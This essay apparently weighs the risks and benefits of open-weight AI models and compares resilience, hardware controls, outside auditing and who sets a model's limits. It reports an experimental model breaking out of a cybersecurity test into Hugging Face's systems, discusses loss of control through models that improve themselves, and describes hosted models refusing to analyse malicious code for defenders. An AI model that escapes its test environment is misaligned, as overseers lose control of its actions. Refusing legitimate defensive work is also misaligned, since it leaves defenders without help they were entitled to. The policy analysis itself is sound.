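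The time available to adapt may be very short. AISI estimates four to seven months for hacking, which would be long enough for a software company to fix known flaws but not to replace old equipment in every hospital. Toner acknowledges that the approach could fail if progress is fast, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes the risk of losing control of AI, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

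### Making attacks less damaging

Society can prepare without waiting for a particular model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that limiting the spread blocks good uses and becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models.

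Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience has an advantage over nonproliferation because it consists of many defences, which also work against attacks that do not involve AI. A ban depends on one barrier, which could fail if a breakthrough made training cheaper.

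Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software security. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted these programs and could often use them better than attackers could, because they had fuller access to their own systems. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, each of which gives the authorities a chance to intervene. The supplier check in the invented example was one such chance.

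The NCSC's finding that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen strongly supports this view. But the attacks also show that many organisations had not followed this long-standing advice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that there was a period in the early internet when teenagers could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and protecting them takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government has been bad at providing. So although the argument for resilience is strong, defences may not improve in time.

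Resilience may also conflict with refusals. Last summer an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Refusals that a determined attacker can avoid still hinder defenders who use the hosted service, unless the provider gives them special access.

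Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. Resilience works least well against attacks that are very hard to contain, such as the release of a new pathogen. In those cases, even slightly reducing the number of attackers could save many lives.

### Controls in chips and data centres

A government could also enforce safety rules through the hardware that runs a model. Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities and refuse to run certain models. Manufacturers could build chips that report their location, or that stop working unless the manufacturer renews a licence. These controls would apply when someone tried to run a model, even if they had already downloaded it.

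These controls are most practical for very large projects. Training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which few organisations can buy or hide. Limiting exports of those chips can reduce how many countries and companies can train such models, but Toner considers it useless against someone with eight processors in a basement. She is also pessimistic about using firmware, the software built into a chip, against terrorists, but thinks that after much more technical work it might help the United States and China check that each is keeping an agreement on advanced AI.

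Altering a published model takes so little computing that monitoring only large training runs would miss it. Catching it would require checking nearly everyone who rents even one processor.

Losing control of a model is a different kind of risk, and large-scale controls suit it better. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post by danielms (2026), argues that the danger comes from leading companies' unreleased models, which might improve themselves until nobody can contain them. According to the post, current open-weight models are not capable enough for this, and smaller developers lack the computing power. It therefore calls for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, but not for a ban on open weights. The post discloses that danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models.

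刘 reports that on 30 November Amodei also proposed considering a limit on development, which would restrict how fast AI improves itself. Few organisations could breach such a limit, so inspectors might be able to watch them all. But a halt or speed limit would not protect anyone from the nine attackers, because they can use existing models.

Government controls can lead to a hosted model being switched off worldwide, which is impossible once a model has been published, but they can also be crude. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

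### The same controls in a censor's hands

To reach an attacker at home, a safety rule would have to work on private computers. The machine would need to do something like this:

1. Detect that a language model is running.
2. Work out whether it is a forbidden model, even if someone has altered the file.
3. Read the user's questions or the model's answers, and compare them with a list of forbidden subjects.
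4. Block the answer or report the user, and download updates to the list.

None of these steps is specific to weapons, so whoever controls the list could add the Tiananmen massacre as easily as a pathogen. China's national standard already calls for something similar in finished products that run a model on a personal device.

Such a system might work better for a censor than for a safety agency. If it cut the number of people using unrestricted models from 10,000 to 1,000 (again an invented number), the censor would reach 99.9% of the country. The remaining users might run graphics cards made before the controls. But the nine attackers have the strongest reasons to find such a card, so all nine could be among the 1,000.

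False alarms would be another drawback. If the system monitored all 10,000 local users and wrongly reported 1% of the innocent ones, it would report about 100 innocent people and at most nine attackers. Biologists, security researchers and novelists would presumably be overrepresented among those wrongly reported. People who knew their computers might report them would also have reason to avoid political questions, even if the law covered only weapons.

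Supporters of hardware controls can reply that a law could cover only very large data centres and measure how much computing they do without reading what people write. American lawmakers have narrowed a proposed restriction before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the law that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

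Another reply is that courts and legislatures can supervise the controls. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private communications and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and government decisions later reversed these restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history as a warning about government overreach, but it also shows that oversight can correct such measures in a country with independent courts.

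Oversight is much less reassuring where the government controls the courts. Russia, for example, now uses its internet filtering equipment against VPNs as well as websites. In China, officials might not regard censorship as a change of purpose. Webster notes in Tech Policy Press that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin. When Xi Jinping calls for AI to be secure and controllable, he could mean controlling dangerous machines, controlling what people say, or both.

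China does not need foreign safety technology to censor, so the argument applies more to governments that could not build such a system themselves. If computers came with monitoring installed, these governments would only need to gain control of the list.

The argument that hardware controls can be narrow in scope is convincing for large data centres, because inspectors can count chips and measure training runs without learning what anyone asked a model. It fails for private computers, because a control that does not inspect people's conversations could not recognise an attacker's misuse. Hardware controls are therefore a plausible way to enforce limits on developing the most advanced AI, but a poor way to stop individuals from misusing models that are already public.

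### What outsiders can inspect

Open weights also help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity and retrain it to see what changes. The studies that used censored Qwen models to test lie detectors needed this access.

Even Seger and colleagues, who think some models should not be released openly, consider openness particularly useful for studying complex safety problems. Nobody knows in advance what to look for, so it helps to have more people running more varied tests, and some behaviour appears only after someone has modified the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire their closed models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them. Published models stay available, but researchers often need the training data as well as the weights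 to find out where a behaviour came from.

A company can get some of the same scrutiny by giving auditors access before release or paying members of the public to report safety problems. OpenAI's early trial of such payments for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, though the company said they revealed few problems that its own testers had not already found. Companies that choose their own auditors may also favor friendly ones. Seger and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring audits of potentially dangerous models.

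Vetted access may leave out the researchers whose findings are least welcome. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access for defensive security research, but that academics who study how models can attack have much more trouble getting it. Those academics can use open-weight models without asking for permission.

This benefit is limited mainly because the most capable models are closed. Methods developed on open-weight models may carry over to them, but a dangerous tendency could appear first in a model that outsiders have never examined. If the greatest danger lies in companies' unreleased models, as danielms argues, publishing older models' weights does not let outsiders inspect the models that matter most. Requiring companies to give independent auditors access to those models would help more, and it would not give attackers the weights.

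### Who sets a model's limits

Whoever runs a closed model decides what it will and will not say. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this gives a few companies too much influence over how people find information and communicate. With an open-weight model, other developers can set different limits. Perplexity could retrain R1 to answer questions about Tiananmen only because DeepSeek had published the weights.

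The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic shows that governments can also use this power over closed models, including against users in other countries. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper and now at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Her view is consistent with the paper, which also counted wider control over AI among the benefits of openness. The disagreement is over whether that benefit outweighs the danger for a particular model.

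For alignment, when many people set the limits, one developer's mistake or one government's demand does not have to affect every system, but the nine attackers can also set their own limits. Someone who mainly fears a government or company dominating everyone else will accept more risk from such attackers than someone who mainly fears a single catastrophic attack, and neither fear is unreasonable.

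Publishing weights does not guarantee variety either, because products built on the same few models can inherit the same faults and political slant, and most users never change the original settings. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China. Such models could improve the defaults for the many people who use what they download unchanged, but an attacker could still choose a different model or remove the safeguards.
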